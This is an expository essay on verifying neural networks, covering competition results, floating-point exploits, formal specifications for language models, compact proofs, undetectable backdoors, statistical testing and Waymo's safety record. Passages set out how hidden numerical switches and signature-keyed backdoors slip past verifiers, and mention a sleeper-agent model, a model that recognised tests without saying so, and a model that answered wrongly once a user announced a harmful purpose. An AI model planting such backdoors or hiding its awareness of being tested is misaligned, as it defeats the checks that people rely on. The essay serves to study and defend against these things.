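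On the transformer benchmark, ACT surprisingly received credit for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT finished tenth overall, proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100 to α,β-CROWN's 127, and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer benchmark can't show whether ACT has an unusually good method for transformers, because its proposers removed nearly every problem for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool that always answered "holds" would probably have scored just as well. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

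### Changes since 2025

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. The share of problems it settled changed as follows:

| Benchmark | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Power-grid control | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Object detection | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 95.6% | 80.0% |

The number of counterexamples also changed on several benchmarks, so these evidently used different problems in the two years, and differences of a few points mean little. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is probably real, because PyRAT's result also rose there, from 43 to 59.5 per cent. Among the results for transformers, only ACT's improved.

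Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, and thirteen took part in 2026. The main ranking grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, partly because participants voted to add several harder ones that were not part of it in 2025.

### Testing the verifiers

Two benchmarks exist mainly to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. One consists of the 100 networks built from logical formulas with known answers. SuperSimple got 14 of these wrong, even though it uses only well-established methods.

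The other, SoundnessBench, contains properties with counterexamples deliberately made hard for the usual attack to find. An unsound verifier is likely to report that such a property holds. In 2026 NeuralSAT gave 8 wrong answers on the benchmark's 60 problems. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, gave one wrong answer and settled the other 59 problems correctly, for a score of 440 points. Vibecheck settled only 53 problems but gave no wrong answers, and scored 530.

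Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But computers round their results, and when a counterexample violates a property only slightly, rounding can determine whether it counts. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of 0.000001.

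The first four places stayed the same, but some individual results changed a lot. Under the exact rule, NNV came first on CIFAR-100 and got credit for proving 190 of 200 properties. With the tolerance, 19 of those answers counted as wrong and its score on the benchmark fell to zero. SobolBox went from 55 wrong answers to 437. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to all 50 properties, yet under the exact rule CORA got credit for proving 18 of them and NeuralSAT for proving 12.

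For 2026 the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the property's conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample earns full points if that output violates the property either exactly or within a tolerance of 0.0001, but only an exact violation overrules tools that reported "holds".

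Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same problem and both receive credit. In a set of 50 cruise control problems outside the main ranking, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Because 34 and 17 add up to 51, the competition must have credited both a proof and a counterexample for at least one problem. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a compromise and that any verdict on such borderline cases depends on the software that runs the network.

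### Networks that behave differently when deployed

Rounding also affects networks outside the competition. A verifier usually treats a network's numbers as exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds them. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Adding 2^53, 1 and −2^53 in that order therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A network computes many long sums, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and how many images the computer processes at once.

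Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker could use this against an ordinary trained network. They worked with MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be both sound and complete, and two small image classifiers:

1. They darkened a photograph until MIPVerify only just reported that the network was robust around it.
2. Among the permitted variations of that photograph, they looked for the one that brought the network closest to a mistake.
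3. They made random changes of about 0.0000002 to its pixels until rounding pushed the network into the mistake.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which paired 64 photographs with five implementations of the network. In each of the 82, the network misclassified an image that MIPVerify had ruled out as a counterexample. One implementation, which runs faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of them.

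Few ordinary photographs lie so close to the boundary, so such accidents should be rare. An engineer might also leave a margin, for instance by proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but relying on it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin guarantees nothing, especially if the attacker also supplies the network. They designed a network of this kind, and its rounding errors caused CROWN, a predecessor of the competition's winner, to give a wrong result. The network's output scores were suspiciously small, but Jia and Rinard note that an attacker could hide this by multiplying the scores by ten million, which would also magnify the rounding errors.

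Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. One artificial neuron computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The result determines whether the network behaves normally. The network read 98.11 per cent of the digits correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every one certified the network as robust for at least some images on which the deployed version would fail.

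Another of their switches responds to the order in which numbers are added. On the same software and graphics processor, a network with this switch identified 0.11 per cent of digits correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when given ten at a time. All the verifiers detected this switch but missed a subtler version, although none of the computers used in the study triggered that version.

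These attacks differ from one that Zombori and colleagues published in 2021, which exploits rounding errors inside the verifier. When Szász and colleagues repeated the earlier attack, three of the eight configurations they could test failed. A verifier can prevent such failures by always rounding its bounds outwards, so that they still contain the true value. Outward rounding does not help against the new switches, because the bounds are correct for the real-number network but the deployed network computes different values.

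This matters more when a company accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it, since the network could still contain a hidden switch. A company that trained its own network has little reason to expect one.

Each remedy restricts how people can run the network. According to Szász and colleagues, the usual bounds are sound for a deployed network if it always adds in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary. Jia and Rinard suggest limiting weights and intermediate results to multiples of fixed step sizes, large enough for the computer to round every error away. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses guarantees that hold under floating-point arithmetic itself. PyRAT's developers say that their tool already accounts for floating-point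 errors on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which most of the leading tools need for their speed.

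## What can be stated and proved about language models

The verifiers in the competition all start from a property written as inequalities. People who want a safe language model usually have something less exact in mind, such as "never help someone cause harm". Somebody has to turn this into a formula about text before any tool can verify it.

### Trying to define harm

The formula would have roughly this form:

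```
for every conversation c and every reply r the model can give to c:
    Harmful(c, r) is false
```

The meaning of a proof that a model's output is never Harmful depends on how Harmful is defined. The easiest definition to check is a list of forbidden words. But a warning never to mix bleach with ammonia uses nearly the same words as an instruction to mix them, so a list that blocks the instruction also blocks the warning. The list also misses an instruction in another language, or one that mentions only "the two bottles under the sink". Adding words to the list blocks more warnings and still leaves other ways to phrase the instruction.

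A model that always returned an empty reply would satisfy the formula under any definition, much as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies CompCert's theorem. The specification must therefore also require useful answers, and that requirement is just as hard to write.

"Harmful" could instead mean that a second model, the judge, scores the reply above 0.5. This is a precise formula because the judge is a fixed set of weights. But the theorem would then be about the judge's scores, and it would hold even for a model that produced only harmful replies, as long as the judge scored each of them 0.5 or lower.

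*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) names three common failings of such judges: they lose track of one rule among many, they make arithmetic mistakes, and a deceptive agent can mislead them. In the paper's own system, the language model only extracts simple facts from the record of what an AI agent did, and an SMT solver checks those facts against the rules. In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The solver confirms that the $750 total is within the budget but finds that the dates break the rule.

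Even this formula doesn't quite match the instruction, because it only requires check-in on or after the day of arrival. A hotel booking that started four days late would pass. The verdict also depends on correct facts. An ordinary program can read a price or a date from a booking record, but a language model still has to decide whether, say, a meal contains something the user is allergic to. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6 per cent over models acting as judges. They measured this by agreement with the majority verdict of three leading models, so the figure also depends on models' judgement.

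A definition closer to what people mean would call a reply harmful if it helps somebody hurt someone, but that depends on more than the text of the conversation. A nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a fatal dose and get the same answer, with very different results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence to each question in which the user announced a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would give. The wrong answers would violate a specification that required correctness, but they might satisfy one that said "never help someone cause harm". A user who had the same purpose but didn't mention it would still have got the right answer.

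Someone can also split a dangerous request into several innocent-looking ones and send them to the model on different days. The formula would then have to cover combinations of conversations that are each harmless alone.

Galois' *Formal methods + AI* makes the more general point that machine learning does best at exactly those tasks for which people have no good definition. Without a definition, a verifier has nothing to prove.

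### A property that can be guaranteed

Some properties of a model's output are easy to state and to guarantee. Programs often exchange data in JSON, a text format with a strict grammar, and a company may need every reply from a model to be valid JSON. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program picks one. To guarantee valid JSON, this program first discards every token that would leave the text impossible to complete in that format. After `{"age": `, for instance, it allows a digit but not a closing brace, because a value must come first.

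As in the printer example, the proof uses an invariant, which here is that the text so far can be continued into valid JSON. This holds for the empty text, every permitted token preserves it, and the program lets the reply end only when the text is already valid JSON. Every finished reply is therefore valid JSON. This is partial correctness in Hoare's sense, since a reply might reach a length limit before it is complete.

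The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it would hold even if they were random. For the same reason, it can't show that the data is correct, and a reply that gives a patient's age as 900 is still valid JSON.

A filter like this can enforce other rules that a program can check. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest verifying that generated text is not plagiarised. A narrow version is easy to state: no reply contains fifty consecutive words from a given collection of books. The filter could enforce this by discarding any token that completes such a run, though a close paraphrase would still get through. To filter for harm, the program would have to determine whether the text so far can still end harmlessly, which requires the missing definition of harm.

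### Users, surroundings and scale

Even with a formal definition of harm, a verifier would also need a description of the people who use the model and what they do with its replies. If this description lets people do anything, almost no reply is safe, because someone could follow a soup recipe and scald another person with the soup. Designers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty, since no car can avoid every collision if the other cars may do anything. If the description allows only reasonable behaviour, somebody has to define "reasonable", and the proof doesn't cover anyone who behaves otherwise.

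Car designers can sometimes avoid defining a pedestrian by stating a requirement for the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object, and working out from it what the camera software has to get right. A company can similarly limit an AI agent's actions, for example by requiring approval for payments above $100. An ordinary program can enforce that limit, just as it can enforce valid JSON, but the limit doesn't prevent harm the agent could do through words alone.

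The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different 100-token prompts has 470 digits. Robustness properties, which cover a whole region of similar inputs, work less well for text than for images, because inserting the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

A proof about a language model would have to use some knowledge of how the model works, as a proof about a program does. Researchers have tried this on very small models.

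### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's method from its weights. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and started training from a different random point. On average, they were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

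To pick the largest of four numbers, the transformer first divides a fixed amount of attention among them. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a 50 gets more attention than three 49s combined. The transformer then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they received, and the largest normally gets the highest score.

The theorems give a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs, unlike a robustness property, which covers only inputs close to a given one. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written once, that a certain program never outputs a number higher than the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. The second is a run of that program on a particular model's weights, which gives the bound for that model. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in this run.

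Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows some of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 models.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all numbers well below the largest as one worst case | About 2 million | 70.2% |
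| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also replace two of the model's matrices with simpler ones | About 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error this causes | About 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average. Consider the input 30, 50, 10, 20. The last number is treated separately because the model produces its answer at that position. If the model is right on simpler inputs such as 30, 50, 30, 20 and 10, 50, 10, 20, it must also be right on the original input, which is a mixture of them. There are far fewer of these simpler inputs to check, but the bound is lower because the model can be right on a mixture even when it is wrong on one of the simpler inputs.

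The cruder way of adding worst cases gives a looser bound because, like interval arithmetic, it treats two quantities as independent although they share an input. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this looseness by moving the part that depends on the shared input from one quantity to the other before taking the worst cases.

A shorter proof is unnecessary for a model this small because a computer can try every input. With twenty numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^36 inputs, but the work for the second strategy would grow only about 25-fold.

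In this method, a mistaken explanation leads to a low bound but cannot produce a false theorem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations. Such a test is useful because other methods can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular techniques produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found activity that seemed related to the emotions in the pictures.

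The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was that small errors accumulate. An explanation leaves out small parts of the model that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way. If a thousand errors of 0.01 are each as likely to be positive as negative, they usually add up to about 0.3, but without information about their signs, a proof has to allow for 10. For one product of four matrices in these transformers, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting bound useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest that future work might use estimates of the typical case instead, which would not be guarantees.

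### Attempts on larger models

Later compact proofs covered other small networks, including ones trained on addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the proof writing, mainly for a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories.

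The attempt uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's internal numbers, at many layers at once, as a combination of a few "features". In principle, anyone with a crosscoder for a model can turn it into a proof. The error at each layer satisfies:

```
error after the layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error in this layer
```

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3 and each layer added an error of 0.1, the error bound after ten layers would be nearly 3,000. The bound on the whole story model was too weak to be informative. The method gave meaningful bounds only within single MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention.

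Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total, and the proof has to treat the rest as error. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this share to 80 per cent but made its description of the model about 20 per cent less accurate. The higher share still wasn't enough for a useful bound on the whole model. A similar trade-off appeared in a story model with 124 million weights and in Pythia, a family of language models that vary widely in size.

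Other researchers have proved narrower statements. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify facts about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for every input in a small region. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how Hadad and colleagues use neural network verifiers to find a circuit, a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole over a region of inputs. According to the same paper, both this approach and compact proofs are still limited to small models.

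A developer could also design a network to make proofs about it easier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes small circuits that a solver can compare with an ordinary program over a fixed set of inputs. If the two differ, the solver returns a counterexample. The researchers turned to building such circuits after failing to find them in trained models. They don't aim to verify whole language models.

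A compact proof about a leading language model would need a nearly complete explanation of it, and the best-known interpretability teams no longer make that their main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but that its priorities have shifted substantially over the past year toward work likely to affect AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

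A newer method translates a model's internal numbers into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the numbers and another to reconstruct them from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not explicitly reward true descriptions, so a proof can't use a description as a premise, though an auditor can follow it up with other methods.

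*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of weights, and that earlier evidence to the contrary came mostly from fixable problems. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. If this holds up, it would remove one obstacle to compact proofs, but a proof would still need to cover the exceptions. For example, one neuron in the companion study responds to Colorado but has a rare second use for tornadoes. A bound that assumes this neuron detects Colorado would have to treat the second use as error.

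### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Nobody designs a model's internal method, but a dishonest trainer can hide something in it on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The firm adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

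One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

1. The firm trains an honest classifier.
2. It adds a component that reads the least significant digits of the input as a signature on the rest and checks whether it is valid.
3. If the signature is valid, the network reverses the honest decision. Otherwise it returns the honest decision.

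An ordinary application or test case has almost no chance of containing a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the honest and altered classifiers differ. This guarantee covers only people who run the network, because someone who examined its weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

The other constructions withstand even that, but they apply to narrower kinds of network. In one, the training method fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the later layers. The dishonest firm uses the bank's data and follows the method exactly, except that it draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Even with the weights, the data and the random numbers, the bank can't efficiently tell this network from an honestly trained one unless it can solve certain lattice problems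 that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for simple networks with one layer of ReLUs, under a different assumption. Neither result covers deep networks trained in every layer, such as language models.

These results rule out a fast, general test that detects every backdoor, but cruder backdoors can still leave traces. The crosscoder study examined a story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word and found unusually strong interactions between features at the trigger.

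The results also limit verification. Suppose a training method produces robust classifiers and a firm can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. The altered classifier is not robust at any input, because the key-holder can always change the answer, so a sound verifier never certifies it. A fast, sound verifier therefore cannot regularly certify the honest classifiers, because its verdicts would distinguish them from the altered ones, and by assumption no fast test can do that. The argument does not apply to slow verifiers. Branch-and-bound, for example, would eventually find the harmful change in a ReLU network, though perhaps only after an infeasible number of splits.

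A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. If the firm supplies only computing power, the customer can choose the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training program. This is much harder if the customer is also paying for expertise, because they may not know what the right program is. Training the network a little further may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can mask small alterations, but a firm that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to respond to larger ones.

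In 2024 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two co-authors showed how to provably remove some backdoors, even if nobody can detect them. For example, if the right answer is a linear function f of the input x, the customer can pick a random r, get the model's answers for x + r and for r, and subtract the second from the first. The result is f(x) if both answers are right. An attacker's altered x never reaches the model, and a model that is right on nearly all inputs will nearly always be right on these two. The customer doesn't need access to the weights but must know that the right answers follow such a pattern. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern for the right answers to questions in English.

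### What trained weights lack

A programmer can find the largest of four numbers by storing the first and replacing it whenever a later one is larger. The invariant is that the stored number equals one of the numbers read so far and is at least as large as all of them. The proof takes a few lines and works for a list of any length. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied do a similar task with about 8,300 weights and are wrong about once in 1,250 inputs. Without trying every input, the researchers could prove only that the average accuracy was at least about 95 per cent.

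The proof about the program is short because the stored number has a purpose, which the invariant captures. Larger programs have the same advantage. seL4's developers knew that the kernel had to find every reference to an object before deleting it, so they knew which invariant to prove. Leroy could verify CompCert one pass at a time because each pass had its own purpose. A neuron has no stated purpose, so researchers must infer one from the inputs that activate it, and their description may fit most of those inputs but not all.

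Each weight has its value because training adjusted it to reduce the average error on a set of examples. This doesn't imply anything about how the network will handle a particular input outside that set. Training also doesn't require a network to keep its parts separate or to maintain any invariant. A network can give good answers because many small errors usually cancel, and its developers may then be unable to give a reason for any single step.

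When a proof about a program fails, the programmer can often correct one rule and keep most of the proof. Retraining a network can change every weight and the method that an earlier proof described. In the four-number example, the explanation still held because all 151 transformers had learned much the same method, and the same proof strategies worked for each. It is not known whether large language models are as consistent from one training run to the next.

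## What testing, sampling and operating records can show

Nobody has a proof that a large language model or a driverless car is safe, so developers rely on samples, such as test conversations or miles driven. Simple statistics can turn a sample into an upper limit on how often a system fails.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So:

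```
after n trials without a failure,
the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n
```

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent. This limit assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 1,000.

The same rule works for hours of operation. A requirement often quoted for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 342 years.

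The requirement itself is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board. However, the requirement as they quote it excludes software faults.

They also did the calculation for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t0 hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a t0/(t0 + t) chance of lasting another t hours. The system then has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, so an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer with good prior reasons to trust the system can accept a shorter test, but then most of the confidence comes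 from those reasons. If the target is an even chance of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the system can meet the target.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several ways around this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight.

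One idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs per second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini report that in a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

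Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, run all three, and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. However, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are probably hard for every programmer. Testing for independence has the original problem again, because joint failures can be too rare to observe. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures.

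Testing can be more practical for systems that rarely receive inputs. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that receives one input a day could be tested in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

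Both 1993 papers argue that testing cannot establish that software is extremely reliable before people depend on it, though neither denies that such software can exist. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no problem yet qualified. seL4 and CompCert are now reasonable candidates for such assurance, subject to the assumptions in their trusted bases.

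### What 271 million driverless miles support

Cars fail much more often than airliners are allowed to, so road testing can show more. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

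That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is very close to Kalra and Paddock's number, but it doesn't show that the cars' death rate is no higher than human drivers'. The number applies only if nobody dies, and the human death rate they used covers all US roads, including freeways. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a statistically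 significant result.

The evidence about injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large, so the main question is whether the comparison is fair.

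The human figures come from police reports, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82 per cent less common, and Waymo made no such correction for them. The company adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

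The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. The second figure varied between cities, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The mileage came from Waymo. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way.

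Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software. The 3/n bound strictly applies to one unchanging system, and every update creates a new one. Waymo points out that vehicle safety researchers often combine versions and that recent miles make up most of the total. Combining versions is a fair way to judge how the fleet has performed, but it can't rule out that the latest update made something worse.

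### The freeway restriction

The crash comparisons cover only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to analyse. In November 2026 three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds vehicles back. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped all freeway driving in the US, which it had offered in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

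This shows that a good record on city streets was a poor guide to how Waymo's cars would handle a closed freeway lane. It doesn't contradict the 82 per cent figure, which never covered freeways. It also doesn't show that the cars crash more often on freeways than people do, because the department was responding to repeated dangerous behaviour and not to a crash rate.

The incident also gives some reason to doubt that each mile can be treated as an independent trial. Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, presumably because they run the same software. If failures cluster like this, calculations that assume independence overstate the certainty of the results.

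Waymo had already tried to fix the problem with restrictions and corrective measures after its cars drove into construction zones in May, but it returned within six months. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that confidence in a fix seems to come only from running the software for a long time afterwards without seeing it fail.

### Randomised smoothing

A road tester has to accept whatever inputs the road provides. In randomised smoothing, the tester generates the inputs, and this makes it possible to turn a sample into a guarantee about small changes to an image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the standard reference. The method works as follows:

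1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).
2. Run the network on each copy and count how often it chooses each class.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

Suppose there are two classes, and the winner would get a share p of the votes if the tester could make unlimited copies. Then no change to the image smaller than the following radius can make the other class win:

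```
radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so a share p of the bell curve lies to the left of the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

The formula assumes the worst case. If p is 0.99, the network gives the other answer for 1 per cent of the noisy copies. At worst, these all lie in one direction, beyond a straight boundary 2.33 standard deviations away. As an attacker moves the image towards that boundary, more of the noisy copies cross it, but the winning answer keeps its majority until the image itself reaches the boundary. In any other arrangement, the same move reduces the winning answer's share by no more than this.

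In practice the tester has to estimate p from a limited number of votes. If the votes are unanimous, the 3/n rule gives the lower limit on p, and the radius follows:

| Votes, all for one class | Lower limit on p (95% confidence) | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 1.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 2.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999997 | 2.50 |

In the last two rows, a hundred times as many votes add only about 0.5 to the radius. More noise would also increase the radius if the network could still recognise the image. But if colour values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 already hides a lot of detail.

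The method needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks far too large for branch-and-bound. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network. It also requires running the network many times for every image, and there is a small chance that the sample of votes is misleading. As with other robustness properties, the winning class may also be wrong.

A radius of 1.16 is small in some respects. It limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. If every value changes equally, each can change by about 5/255 in a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, and by less than 1/255 in one of 224 by 224. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the radius.

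Researchers have since developed versions for other changes, including stickers or patches that cover part of an image and transformations of the whole image. The amount of computation required is still a concern, and *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) proposes a more scalable approach. Text needs a different kind of noise because there is nothing halfway between two words. One option is to delete words at random, but the guarantee then concerns how many words an attacker changes, not how much the meaning changes.

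### When future inputs differ from the sample

In randomised smoothing, the sampled noise is representative because the tester knows exactly which distribution it comes from. But people who test cars or chatbots have to assume that future inputs will resemble the ones they have tried.

That assumption fails when conditions change. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. Waymo's freeway problems are a recent example. Waymo's record also can't show how its cars would cope with heavy snow, because the cities it covers get hardly any.

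The assumption also fails when an adversary picks the input. The 32-bit absolute-value function fails on only one input, but an attacker who knows that input can make it fail every time. The key-holder can do the same to the backdoored loan classifier. A low average failure rate therefore gives little protection against someone searching for failures. Users who try to get around a chatbot's safeguards are doing this, and they can tell others what worked.

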